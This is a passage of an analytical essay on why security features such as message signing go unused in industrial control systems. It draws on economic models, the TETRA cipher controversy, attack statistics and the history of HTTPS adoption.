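The economic case goes back to *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson. Its first example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, though they spent more on security than American banks. Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

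Makers of industrial controllers often don't pay for the damage that insecure settings allow. If a forged command stops a water company's pumps, the company pays for the repairs and its customers go without water, but the supplier has already been paid. After the Polish attack, Hitachi Energy pointed to its customers' cyber-hygiene. The manufacturer whose OPC UA devices shared one certificate pointed to a manual that nobody read. Both may have been right about their customers, but a supplier that had to pay for the damage would have had more reason to choose safer settings.

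The cash machines are only indirect evidence for this. Banks ran them, so they suggest that operators respond to liability, and Anderson gives no comparable figures for equipment makers. His printer example is more relevant. A company selling authentication chips had told him that some printer makers were using cryptography to recognise their own toner cartridges. If a customer fitted a competitor's cartridge, the printer quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300. The checks were switched on and enforced from the start, and the printer makers managed the keys themselves because the checks protected their profits. They also had an easier job than a controller maker, whose product has to work with its rivals' equipment.

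Suppliers can also profit from leaving a feature out of the basic product. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. A roof would have cost little. Software firms similarly sell one program at several prices and disable features in the cheap version.

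Suppose a supplier has 100 customers who will pay $1,000 for a controller, and 20 of them would pay another $500 for message signing, which costs the supplier nothing to enable.

| What the supplier does | Customers who buy | Revenue | Sites that can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes signing at $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 | 100 |
| Includes signing at $1,500 | 20 | $30,000 | 20 |
| Sells signing as a $500 licence | 100 | $110,000 | 20 |

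With these invented numbers, the supplier earns most from the licence, which leaves 80 sites without signing. This shows why a supplier might charge for a feature that costs almost nothing to provide, as some of the operators CISA interviewed said theirs did.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Anderson's other argument comes from the economist George Akerlof, whose 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" concerned used cars. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who assume even odds will offer $2,000, and at that price owners of good cars won't sell. Buyers then notice that every car on offer is bad, and the price falls to $1,000.

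The same can happen with security. Suppose a sound signature check is worth $300 to a water company, a badly made one is worth nothing, and a careful supplier spends $100 per controller to make a sound one. If the company thinks a fraction q of the advertised checks are sound, it will pay up to $300q extra. The careful supplier recovers its $100 only if q is at least a third. Below that, careful suppliers lose money and stop making sound checks, which lowers q further.

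Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), made the same argument about software, adding that even the vendor often does not know how secure its product is. The blog Financial Cryptography (2006) argued that this ruled out Akerlof's model, which needs a seller who knows more than the buyer. It proposed a "market for silver bullets", in which people trade products they believe will solve everything.

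Whichever model is right, the argument explains some faults better than others. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a controller arrives with signing switched on, but would have far more trouble finding out whether the cryptography is sound or how much work it will take to enrol sixty devices. Hidden quality therefore helps explain why many security features are poor or awkward to use, while suppliers' incentives better explain why a feature is visibly off or sold separately.

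### How a check becomes an option

Suppliers ship new devices with security off partly so that they work with old equipment. CISA says that compatibility often requires this, and that suppliers then issue long guides on how to turn off the insecure services. A water company that replaces three of its sixty controllers a year needs twenty years to replace them all, and until then the new ones have to communicate with the old. By the end, all sixty might be able to sign their messages without any doing so. The company would then need a single project to switch signing on across the whole plant, which CISA says is hard to fund from an operating budget.

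Standards committees face a similar choice. A mandatory check would make some members' existing products non-compliant, which gives those members a reason to oppose it, but they can ignore an optional one. Committees that work by consensus are probably especially likely to make checks optional. In their evaluation of IPsec, a set of protocols for protecting internet traffic, the cryptographers Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier complained that its committee had added options to satisfy different factions. They recommended making authentication compulsory in the protocol that encrypts IPsec traffic and leaving only the encryption optional.

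Governments can also limit what a standard may offer, and TETRA is the best-documented example.

### TETRA's 32-bit cipher

A group of cryptographers within ETSI designed four ciphers for TETRA in the 1990s, and ETSI added three more in 2022. Export controls and ETSI's own rules determine who may use each cipher.

| Cipher | Approved for | Stated key | Effective key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | General use, including utilities and railways | 80 bits | 32 bits |
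| TEA2 | Emergency services in Europe | 80 bits | No known reduction |
| TEA3 | Emergency services outside Europe | 80 bits | No known reduction |
| TEA4 | General use, rarely adopted | 80 bits | 56 bits |
| TEA7 (2022) | General use | 192 bits | 56 bits |

TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits in a register before it produces the secret stream that encrypts the traffic. Instead of trying every key, an attacker can try all 2³² possible values of the register, about 4.3 billion. Midnight Blue's researchers could do this on an ordinary laptop in less than a minute. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years. Since TETRA has no message check, an attacker who recovers the key can also forge commands.

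Utilities had little chance of finding this out because ETSI gave the ciphers only to approved manufacturers, which had to sign non-disclosure agreements and protect their radios against reverse engineering. Meijer and colleagues argued that these terms kept integrators and users uninformed, while hostile states probably had the specification anyway.

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter about the origins of the TEA1 cipher. He said that some of its designers worked for governments, and that the committee that wrote the rest of the standard learned of the shortened key only when it received the finished cipher. He also said that a cipher with a full 80 bits of strength could not have been exported, and that European companies had sometimes been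 refused permission to sell TEA3 abroad and had to supply TEA1 instead.

Akerlof's model fits TEA1 closely. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that the vendors knew about the reduction and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd said customers were responsible for deciding whether a system was secure enough, and that they should have inferred from the existence of several ciphers that some were weaker. When Zetter replied that a utility would hear only about the cipher it was allowed to buy, Murgatroyd agreed. The "silver bullets" model fits the flaws in the surrounding protocol better, since Murgatroyd said ETSI had not known about three of them either.

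### ETSI's defence

ETSI (2023) and the TETRA industry association, TCCA, responded to the researchers on 24 July 2023. They said that national security agencies had helped to specify TETRA's security and that export regulations determined the strength of its encryption, but that this did not amount to a "backdoor". They also said that the researchers had found no weakness in TEA2 or TEA3, and that end-to-end encryption made up for the weakness in TEA1. They knew of no attacks on working networks, they said, and ETSI's *TCCE Activity Report 2023* repeated that nobody had reported a successful attack on an operational system since the early 1990s.

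The export rules explain why ETSI could not offer everyone a strong cipher, but not why it concealed TEA1's weakness. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that ETSI could have met the rules with an openly stated 32-bit key. Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue told Dark Reading that, as far as he knew, nobody had advertised TEA1 as weaker than its counterparts. He also dismissed the lack of known attacks, because an attacker can record and decrypt TEA1 traffic without leaving a trace.

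Murgatroyd suggested to Zetter that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, which is doubtful. In 1995, the year ETSI standardised TETRA, the French researcher Damien Doligez used his institute's spare computers to recover a 40-bit key used by the export version of a web browser in about eight days. A 32-bit key has 256 times fewer possibilities, so the same machines would have needed about 45 minutes if they could test TEA1 keys equally fast.

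End-to-end encryption protects those who buy it, but in 2025 Midnight Blue found a similar flaw in one version. According to The Stack, a product from the radio maker Sepura had an option that cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The researchers thought other makers' products were likely to have the same or similar problems but had not verified this. A laptop that can search every 32-bit key in one minute would need about 32 years to search every 56-bit key, but a thousand such laptops could do it in twelve days.

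ETSI's claim about the stronger ciphers has held up better. Alich and colleagues found odd design choices in TEA3, including a key register that splits into two halves, but could not turn them into a practical attack.

ETSI also reversed its position on secrecy. Murgatroyd had told Zetter that the 2022 ciphers would stay private too because governments strongly recommended it, although ETSI could have published them on its own authority. In October 2023 his committee agreed to publish all the ciphers, along with the algorithms that authenticate radios. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s and that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a cipher is widely used. It released the original ciphers in July 2024 in *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2024). A utility can now look up how strong TEA7 is before buying it, although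 export rules may still prevent it from buying a stronger cipher.

Export controls do not explain the gaps in TETRA's authentication. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on such controls, restricts cryptography that keeps data secret but has long exempted authentication and digital signatures. ETSI could therefore have required radios to prove their identity in every security class. Murgatroyd himself cited mutual authentication as TETRA's protection against false base stations, yet the standard leaves it optional for both radios and networks in classes 1 and 2. This option, rather than a weak cipher, seems to have harmed Taiwan's high-speed railway.

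### What CISA tells buyers to ask for

*Secure by Demand*, which CISA and eleven partner bodies published on 13 January 2025, proposes that operators use their buying power. It lists twelve things to look for in industrial products, several of which address the faults described above.

| Fault | What buyers should look for |
|---|---|
| The feature is off on delivery | Secure settings and current protocols on by default, older insecure ones disabled |
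| The feature costs extra | All security features in every version, at no additional charge |
| The feature is awkward to run | Certificates that staff can install and renew without being security experts |
| Equipment from different makers does not combine | Open standards for communication, logs and backups |
| Quality is hidden | A published account of the attacks the maker considered and how the product resists them |
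| Every unit has the same password | No default passwords, including any built into the firmware |

Buyers can easily check some security properties, such as whether a controller has a factory password. They have to take more on trust when the maker describes how the product resists attack. An independent evaluation would help, but Anderson warned that evaluators can have bad incentives as well. Under the old Orange Book scheme, the American government evaluated the products it relied on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, and so has a reason to pick an undemanding one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the scheme had not worked well in any of them.

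The guide is voluntary and gives no figures on how many operators buy this way. A single waterworks that orders three controllers a year is unlikely to change a manufacturer's product line. Buyers who insist on better products may pay more while others wait for the improvements, which could lead to the kind of standoff Ozment and Schechter described. A large utility, or a group of small ones using the same tender conditions, would have more influence.

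Some economists would prefer to change who pays for failures. Anderson and Moore argue that liability belongs with whoever can best manage the risk, which for a default setting is usually the supplier. But they also note that a flaw in a popular product can harm many customers at once, a kind of risk that insurers dislike. For this reason, they doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it liable for its software. A maker of widely used grid controllers might have the same trouble.

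### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers can answer that they build what customers order, and that a water company will return a new controller that cannot communicate with a thirty-year-old pump and buy a rival's. CISA accepts much of this, and says the demand for compatibility leads some suppliers to leave cryptography out of new devices. Two equipment makers, Schneider Electric and Xylem, contributed to the guide.

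CISA suggests that new devices should communicate securely by default and use an older method only when the device at the other end requires it. Alternatively, the supplier can build a gateway into the new device that translates for old equipment. Plants could then become more secure as old equipment wore out, without switching everything over at once. But an attacker could exploit the fallback by posing as a device too old to sign messages, so the operator would still need an inventory of which devices can sign.

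Compatibility is a good reason to leave message signing off when a plant has mixed equipment. But it doesn't explain why suppliers charge a licence fee for a feature the device already contains, and it is a poor excuse for shipping every unit with the same password. It also doesn't apply to firmware checks, which don't involve neighbouring equipment. A supplier might leave the check off so that customers can reinstall older, unsigned versions, but it could then have the controller prompt the owner to turn the check on once a signed version is running.

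## The view that leaving it off is often reasonable

Some operators would have reasons to leave signature checks off even if suppliers shipped every controller with a working one at no extra charge. Attackers rarely try to stop any particular water company's pumps. One firewall can shield hundreds of controllers, including old ones that can't sign. A failed check can block a genuine safety command, and the check itself may have a flaw, as the firmware check for the Polish wind farms' controllers did. If this view is right, some of the unused authentication in earlier sections reflects good judgement.

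### Sixteen thousand dollars a year

Suppose a water company faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $2 million, and message signing would stop the attack 80% of the time. On average, signing saves the company

0.01 × $2,000,000 × 0.8 = $16,000 a year.

If equipment, certificates and staff time cost $60,000 a year, signing leaves the company $44,000 a year worse off. Signing would pay for itself only if the chance of attack were at least 3.75% a year, or about one attack every 27 years.

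Signing can also cause losses. If a lapsed certificate stopped the waterworks once in twenty years at a cost of $200,000, the average loss would be $10,000 a year, and the net saving would fall to $6,000. Equipment that only raises an alarm when a certificate expires would avoid most of this loss. Richard Groome told Industrial News that the boundaries of a safety certification can prevent a site from simply switching on new protection, presumably because changing a certified system may mean reassessing it.

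### The 37% rule

An operator also has to decide how much to spend on security overall. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) concluded that, under their assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without the extra security.

They write L for the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and v for the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected loss is then vL. If the firm spends z on extra security, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the firm's net benefit is

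[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Where that point lies depends on S, and Gordon and Loeb worked out the answer for two classes of function:

S₁ = v / (αz + 1)^β and S₂ = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how well the money works. The second class is easier to follow, because each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by the same proportion. It can be rewritten as S₂ = v·e^(−kz), with k = −α ln v. The last dollar just pays for itself when k·vL·e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(k·vL)/k. If m stands for k·vL, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

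z / vL = ln(m) / m.

This share peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, when m = e. If m is larger, security works so well that a little is enough, and if m is smaller, security does too little to justify much spending. In the first class, the share also stays below 1/e, and its maximum is 25% when β = 1. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool built on the model, cites later work that links the rule to functions whose logarithm is convex, as is true of both classes.

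The water company's expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the rule would cap its spending at about $7,400. But the cap doesn't apply well to a feature that an operator has to buy whole, because Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can add security a little at a time, with no fixed costs and with the first dollars doing the most good. If signing cost $10,000 a year, it would exceed the cap but still be worth buying, because it saves $16,000. The $60,000 price is too high because it exceeds $16,000, regardless of the cap.

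Gordon and Loeb show that, in the second class, a firm may do best to spend nothing on an extremely vulnerable system, because a modest sum barely reduces the risk. For example, signing commands would be a poor first purchase for a wind farm whose controllers still have factory passwords, since an attacker could log in with those.

Gordon and Loeb excluded national and public assets and catastrophic losses from their model, and acknowledged that there is no simple way to work out the probabilities. They also assumed that the firm cares only about average losses, but a company that could not survive a $2 million loss might sensibly pay more than $16,000 a year to avoid it.

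They also treat the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest in breaking in. In that model, the defender's best choice may be to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and the Gordon–Loeb figure is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability.

### Herley's one second a day

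Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to ordinary computer users in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that people who choose weak passwords and click past warnings are behaving rationally, because following security advice requires daily effort from everyone but helps only the few who would otherwise become victims. Security experts often call these people lazy.

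Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more of users' time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. In general, if an attack does harm H to each victim and the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of being a victim by Δp, the advice is worth following only if it takes less time or money per year than Δp × H. For the water company, Δp is 0.8% and H is $2 million, which gives the same $16,000.

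Herley estimated that phishing, in which fake websites collect passwords, caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. He thought experts overlook this because they describe the worst case. If a fraction p of users become victims, the worst case is 1/p times the average. The water company's $2 million is likewise a hundred times its expected yearly loss.

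Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a web user from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from honest sites whose certificates had expired, carried the wrong name or lacked an outside authority's signature. Plant engineers can expect something similar, since certificates in control systems will lapse far more often than attackers will appear. But Herley also observed that fraudsters avoided using certificates so they wouldn't set off the warning, so a check can deter attacks without ever catching one. He did not conclude that the web could do without certificates.

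Herley inferred from users' behaviour that they had judged the risks better than the experts had. That inference is weaker for plant operators. Web users see warnings often and learn that ignoring them rarely causes harm, but an operator who faces one attack a century has almost no experience to learn from.

Herley also compared the effort of all users with total losses, including those that banks absorb. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, so his argument that reading web addresses isn't worth the effort still holds. A security feature that isn't worth the effort to a waterworks can become worthwhile once other people's losses are counted.

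### What outsiders lose

If the pumps stop, households go without water, factories close and a hospital may have to move patients. Suppose these outsiders would lose another $10 million. Signing is then worth

0.01 × $12,000,000 × 0.8 = $96,000 a year

to everyone together, which is more than the $60,000 it costs. The company still gains only $16,000 of this, so it can do the sum correctly and leave signing off although the region as a whole would be better off with it. Outsiders gain the other $80,000. If they paid the company anything between $44,000 and $80,000 a year to adopt signing, both sides would benefit, but thousands of customers have no easy way to arrange that.

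Past incidents suggest that outsiders' losses can be very large. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which halted a pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel supply for six days. It also estimates that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did £1.9 billion of harm to the wider economy. Neither case is evidence for signing commands, since both attackers disrupted production without forging any.

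### How likely is an attack?

The 1% is the least certain number in the calculation, and a company can't estimate it precisely from its own history. Suppose a company has run 20 pumping stations for 15 years without an attack, which makes 300 station-years. If the true yearly chance per station is 1%, the probability of no attacks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can be fairly confident that the chance is not much above 1%, but it can't distinguish 0.5% from 0.005%. Even this assumes that attacks on different stations are independent, whereas in Poland attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms on the same day.

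Public sources record few cyberattacks with physical consequences. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) found 57 in industry and infrastructure worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The report counts only deliberate attacks found in public sources and calls its total an underestimate.

Surveys produce much higher numbers. In a 2026 poll of 696 practitioners by the training company SANS, 34% reported an incident in the past year, and 72% of the incidents caused downtime, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). That implies about 170 respondents had downtime, three times the number of attacks in the worldwide public count. The survey counts any facility or system downtime, and people who have had an incident may be more willing to answer. Still, an operator could use the public count to justify a chance of one in several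 thousand and the survey to justify one in four.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Ginter and colleagues reported that attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) had doubled. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, pointed out that the total had risen from 7 to 14, with state attacks falling from 6 to 3 and hacktivist attacks rising from 1 to 11. He considered the numbers too small for percentages to be useful.

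The calculation also depends on the chance of an attack that signing would stop, which is smaller than the chance of any attack. Peterson counted 23 of the 57 cases as ransomware, in which criminals typically lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Ransomware can stop a factory without touching a controller. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs don't need control system access to disrupt industrial production* (2026) reports that the Australian producer Mackay Sugar stopped milling at two of its three Queensland mills in June 2026 after a cyberattack, but the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had reached Mackay's control systems. If three-quarters of the attacks behind the 1% left the controllers untouched, signing would stop 20% of the total instead of 80%.

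Physical attacks may be rare partly because few attackers understand the machinery. Sending a command to an unprotected controller is easy, but choosing one that will cause damage takes engineering knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who forced open the valves of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, flooding the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroying them. It contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, which deletes itself because of a mistake in its targeting check.

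That protection may be weakening. Dragos reported that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 copying configuration and alarm files to learn how plants work (Help Net Security, *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, 2026). Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, said AI tools could help less skilled attackers learn the same things from public manuals and drawings (TechTarget, *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, 2026). In the same article, Paddy Harrington of Forrester says he thinks criminal gangs have little interest in physical harm because hurting people is bad for business. Operators who estimate the chance of attack from past incidents should probably raise their estimate, but nobody can say by how much.

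### Whether attacks bring more attacks

The 1% would also be too low if one attack encouraged others. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extend the Gordon–Loeb model to allow for this. Each attack raises the rate of further attacks by an amount b, and the increase then fades at a rate c. On average, each attack directly triggers b/c more, and those trigger others in turn, so the long-run rate is the starting rate multiplied by

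1 / (1 − b/c).

In one of their simulations, b is 9 and c is 15, which gives a multiplier of 2.5. If copying raised the water company's chance by the same factor, from 1% to 2.5%, signing would be worth $40,000 a year to the company, which is still less than it costs.

Callegaro and colleagues cite studies in which data breaches and attacks on internet services came in clusters, but offer no comparable evidence about sabotage of industrial plants. Their model also doesn't test whether success in particular attracts imitators, because a failed attack raises the attack rate as much as a successful one. Copying still seems plausible where many sites use the same product. The Polish attackers used the same kinds of factory password and corrupted firmware at one farm after another.

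### Firewalls instead of signatures

Some operators told CISA that they preferred segmentation to secure protocols, mostly because of cost. Segmentation is a substitute that divides a network so that only certain machines can reach the controllers. It needs no keys in the controllers and works with equipment of any age. Ginter and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners now treat it as a key part of industrial security, not just a way to make up for missing features, though Ginter's employer, Waterfall Security Solutions, sells segmentation hardware.

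A working firewall reduces the value of signing because it leaves fewer attacks to stop. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the sum | Yearly worth to the company | Yearly worth to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | $96,000 |
| Copying raises the chance of attack to 2.5% | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Signing stops only 20% of attacks | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Segmentation already stops 60% of attacks | $6,400 | $38,400 |

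At $60,000 a year, signing costs the company more than it saves in every row. With the other figures unchanged, it is worth its cost to society as a whole only if segmentation stops fewer than 37.5% of attacks.

No one seems to know the true percentage, because attacks blocked by a firewall are rarely recorded. There are enough known failures that 60% looks optimistic against a determined attacker. According to GovWin IQ, CISA warned in its study of operators that Chinese state-sponsored groups had repeatedly reached American field networks that were supposedly segmented. CISA (2025) also described a search for intruders with the US Coast Guard at a critical-infrastructure organisation. They found none, but they did find too little separation between the office and control networks.

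Attackers often cross the boundary with a real employee's login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* (2026) reports that Dragos found ransomware groups doing this in 2025 with stolen or bought passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents to the SANS survey cited compromised logins shared between office and control systems. Even a complete break between networks can fail. Vardhan and colleagues recall that the Stuxnet malware reached Iran's isolated Natanz site on USB drives.

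These failures don't all strengthen the case for signing. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (2026) points out that an engineering workstation has to be able to program controllers, so the firewall must let its commands through. An attacker who takes over that workstation gets past both segmentation and signing. Signing helps against an intruder who has reached the control network without taking over a machine that holds a suitable key, as the attackers may have done at the second Polish power plant.

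Monitoring, the other common substitute, can shorten an attack but usually can't prevent the first forged command from taking effect. In the SANS survey, organisations detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. Only 13% of respondents claimed they could fully see an attack's progress across their office and control systems. Dragos found that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days in industrial environments before being noticed or launching the attack.

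### Who has done the sum?

An engineer who estimates these numbers, buys a firewall and decides against signing has made a reasonable decision, even if the estimates turn out to be wrong. But signing is also off if the engineer never opened the security settings, and a network scan can't distinguish the two cases. There seems to be no published survey in which operators were asked directly whether they weighed the choice.

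Some of CISA's interviewees had clearly thought about secure communication, but people who agree to a long interview on the subject have probably thought about it more than most.

To estimate the $2 million, a water company has to know how long it could run its pumps by hand after an attack, and the SANS survey suggests that many operators lack this information. In the survey, 40% of practitioners did not know whether their critical processes could keep running safely in manual mode, and only 15% said they could for more than 48 hours. Every security leader who answered a related question expected the plant to keep running through a full compromise of its office systems, 62% of them by temporarily switching to manual controls. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing, though SANS cautions that this group was smaller than the main sample.

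Leaving a security feature off is harder to justify when it is cheap to enable. Suppose that enabling a firmware check or replacing a factory password costs $1,000 a year in staff time and stops 80% of attacks that would each cost $2 million. The change pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 0.0625%, or one in 1,600. An operator who had worked this out would leave the setting alone only if they thought the risk was extremely small or the change unusually disruptive. The operators of the Polish wind farms left both the factory passwords and the firmware check as they were, which looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice.

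This indirect evidence suggests that operators more often leave features off without considering the choice than after weighing it, especially when the features are inexpensive. An unconsidered choice can still be right, and leaving signing off on old equipment often will be. But an operator who has written down a 1% estimate can revise it on learning that attackers have begun to study similar plants, whereas one who never made an estimate has little reason to look at the setting again.

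## Whether defaults, mandates or attacks raise real use

The four explanations predict different results when a supplier changes a default, a government issues a mandate or an attack occurs. For example, if a supplier ships a security check switched on, an engineer who never opens the security settings will leave it on, but one who has worked out that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits will turn it off.

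| What changes | Nobody gains by adopting first | Running it costs too much | Suppliers leave it optional | Leaving it off is often reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature becomes the default | Use jumps, then spreads to people the default did not reach | Use jumps, then falls as operators turn it off | Use jumps and stays high | Use stays high only where the risk is high |
| It becomes free and automatic | Slow growth, then a sudden rise | A large, early rise | Little change unless it is also switched on | A rise wherever the cost drops below the expected loss |
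| A law requires it | Others follow once enough have complied | Operators do the minimum and maintain it badly | Use rises if the law binds suppliers | Grudging compliance and little enforcement |
| A publicised attack | Little change, since everyone still waits | A short rise that fades | A rise only where the supplier changes the product | A rise among all operators who face the same risk |

Changes that could raise use rarely happen one at a time. For example, a web hosting company may give its customers a free certificate and also install it for them, which removes a cost and changes a default. If use then rises, either change or both could be the reason.

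### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, sends web pages inside TLS, as Modbus Security does with pump commands. The browser checks that a recognised authority issued the site's certificate for that name, so an attacker on the line cannot pose as the site or alter its pages. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) points out that major browsers and web servers had supported HTTPS for years, so a site owner who adopted it could protect nearly every visitor without waiting for anyone else to upgrade. Yet in August 2017 only 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites offered it, and 45% of the next 990,000.

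To use HTTPS, a website's owner had to buy a certificate, configure the server, fix any part of the page that still loaded insecurely and renew the certificate every year or two. Aertsen's master's thesis, *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (2016), adds that forgetting to renew can take the site down. He also suggests that hosting companies might reserve HTTPS for their more expensive packages to get customers to pay more, much as the railways Dupuit described left third-class carriages without roofs to sell second-class tickets.

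Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, issued its first certificate in September 2015. A program on the owner's web server requests a certificate and receives it after passing a test set by the authority, such as placing a particular file on the site. The program can renew the certificate automatically before it expires.

The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from below 30% to about 80% in about five years and has stayed there, according to the Internet Security Research Group (2025). In the United States it is close to 95%. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in Chrome from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, followed by a plateau. The starting point depends on the measure. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) puts the share of encrypted page loads at 39%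 when Let's Encrypt began.

The share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS had been rising by about one percentage point every four months, and after Let's Encrypt opened it rose by about one point a month, according to the security researcher Helme in *The encrypted web is coming*. Five years at the old pace would have added 15 points, but the share rose by about 50.

Free certificates probably don't explain all of the other 35 points. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists outreach, developer tools and browser changes among the efforts at the time. Google ranked HTTPS sites higher in its search results. Chrome began warning people about insecure login pages in January 2017. Hunt (2017), in *HTTPS adoption has reached the tipping point*, credited browser changes with part of the growth. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance had also given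 site owners a new reason to encrypt.

Some of Let's Encrypt's growth came from site owners switching from other certificate authorities. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, 2019) examined 94,000 sites that had stayed among the million most popular since 2015 and were using Let's Encrypt certificates. Three-quarters had previously had HTTPS through another authority. Less popular sites were more often new to HTTPS. A 2016 count by a Mozilla engineer, cited in *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016), found that 90% of the domains using Let's Encrypt were new to the web's certificate system.

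### Who switched HTTPS on

According to Aertsen, hosting companies, rather than individual site owners, drove 68% of Let's Encrypt's growth in its first year, and three companies that certified their customers' sites in bulk covered 47%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, credited much of that year's growth to large hosts such as WordPress.com, Shopify and OVH making HTTPS their default (Price, 2016).

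Mirian and colleagues came closest to comparing similar operators under different defaults. They signed up with eight hosting providers as small customers, recorded what they had to do to get HTTPS, and compared this with the share of each provider's less popular sites that had HTTPS.

| Provider | What a small customer had to do | Sites with HTTPS, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Nothing (free and automatic) | 80.6% |
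| Amazon | Set it up, usually with a free certificate | 60.0% |
| OVH | Nothing (free and automatic) | 49.2% |
| Hetzner | Request a free certificate | 42.8% |
| GoDaddy | Pay extra | 23.8% |
| None (self-hosted) | Everything | 25.4% |

Cloudflare and GoDaddy fit the view that suppliers' choices matter, but OVH fits less well, since its customers had HTTPS installed for them and still trailed Amazon's. This may be partly because OVH also rents out servers that customers set up themselves, and the researchers, who assigned sites to providers by network address, may have counted sites on those servers too. Customers also choose their provider, and Cloudflare sells protection against attacks, so its customers may care more about security than GoDaddy's.

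Another comparison in the same study better separates the effect of cost from that of defaults. The free program Certbot obtains Let's Encrypt certificates and configures the server, but the owner has to find and run it. At the time, it worked with four kinds of server software, including the two most common. If cost and effort had been the main obstacle, sites running that software should have been well ahead of other sites.

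Among less popular sites, Certbot support had almost no relation to HTTPS use, scoring 0.003 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (one fully predicts the other). The measure is crude, because owners of sites on unsupported software could use other tools and some hosts had their own. Still, automation seems to have helped much more when the host ran it than when each site owner had to install it.

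Manousis and colleagues found in 2016 that only 54% of the domains that had obtained a free Let's Encrypt certificate were using it. Some owners may have requested one out of curiosity. Similarly, a supplier's sales records would include a plant that accepted a free licence for message signing but never finished installing it.

Defaults do not fully explain HTTPS use either. By early 2019, the largest providers that automatically gave every customer a certificate accounted for only 34% of the names in Let's Encrypt certificates, according to Aas. Many of the rest belonged to customers of cloud companies, who had to choose HTTPS themselves, or to sites run through control panels with Let's Encrypt built in.

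Owners struggled with upkeep, as the cost explanation predicts. Among less popular sites whose certificates ran out between August and December 2017, Mirian and colleagues found that 60% renewed only after the old certificate had expired. Only 0.08% never renewed, so few owners abandoned HTTPS. Among Let's Encrypt renewals, 2.9% came late, about a twentieth of the 60% rate. The populations and dates differ, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that the tenfold gain from automation in the water company's example is plausible.

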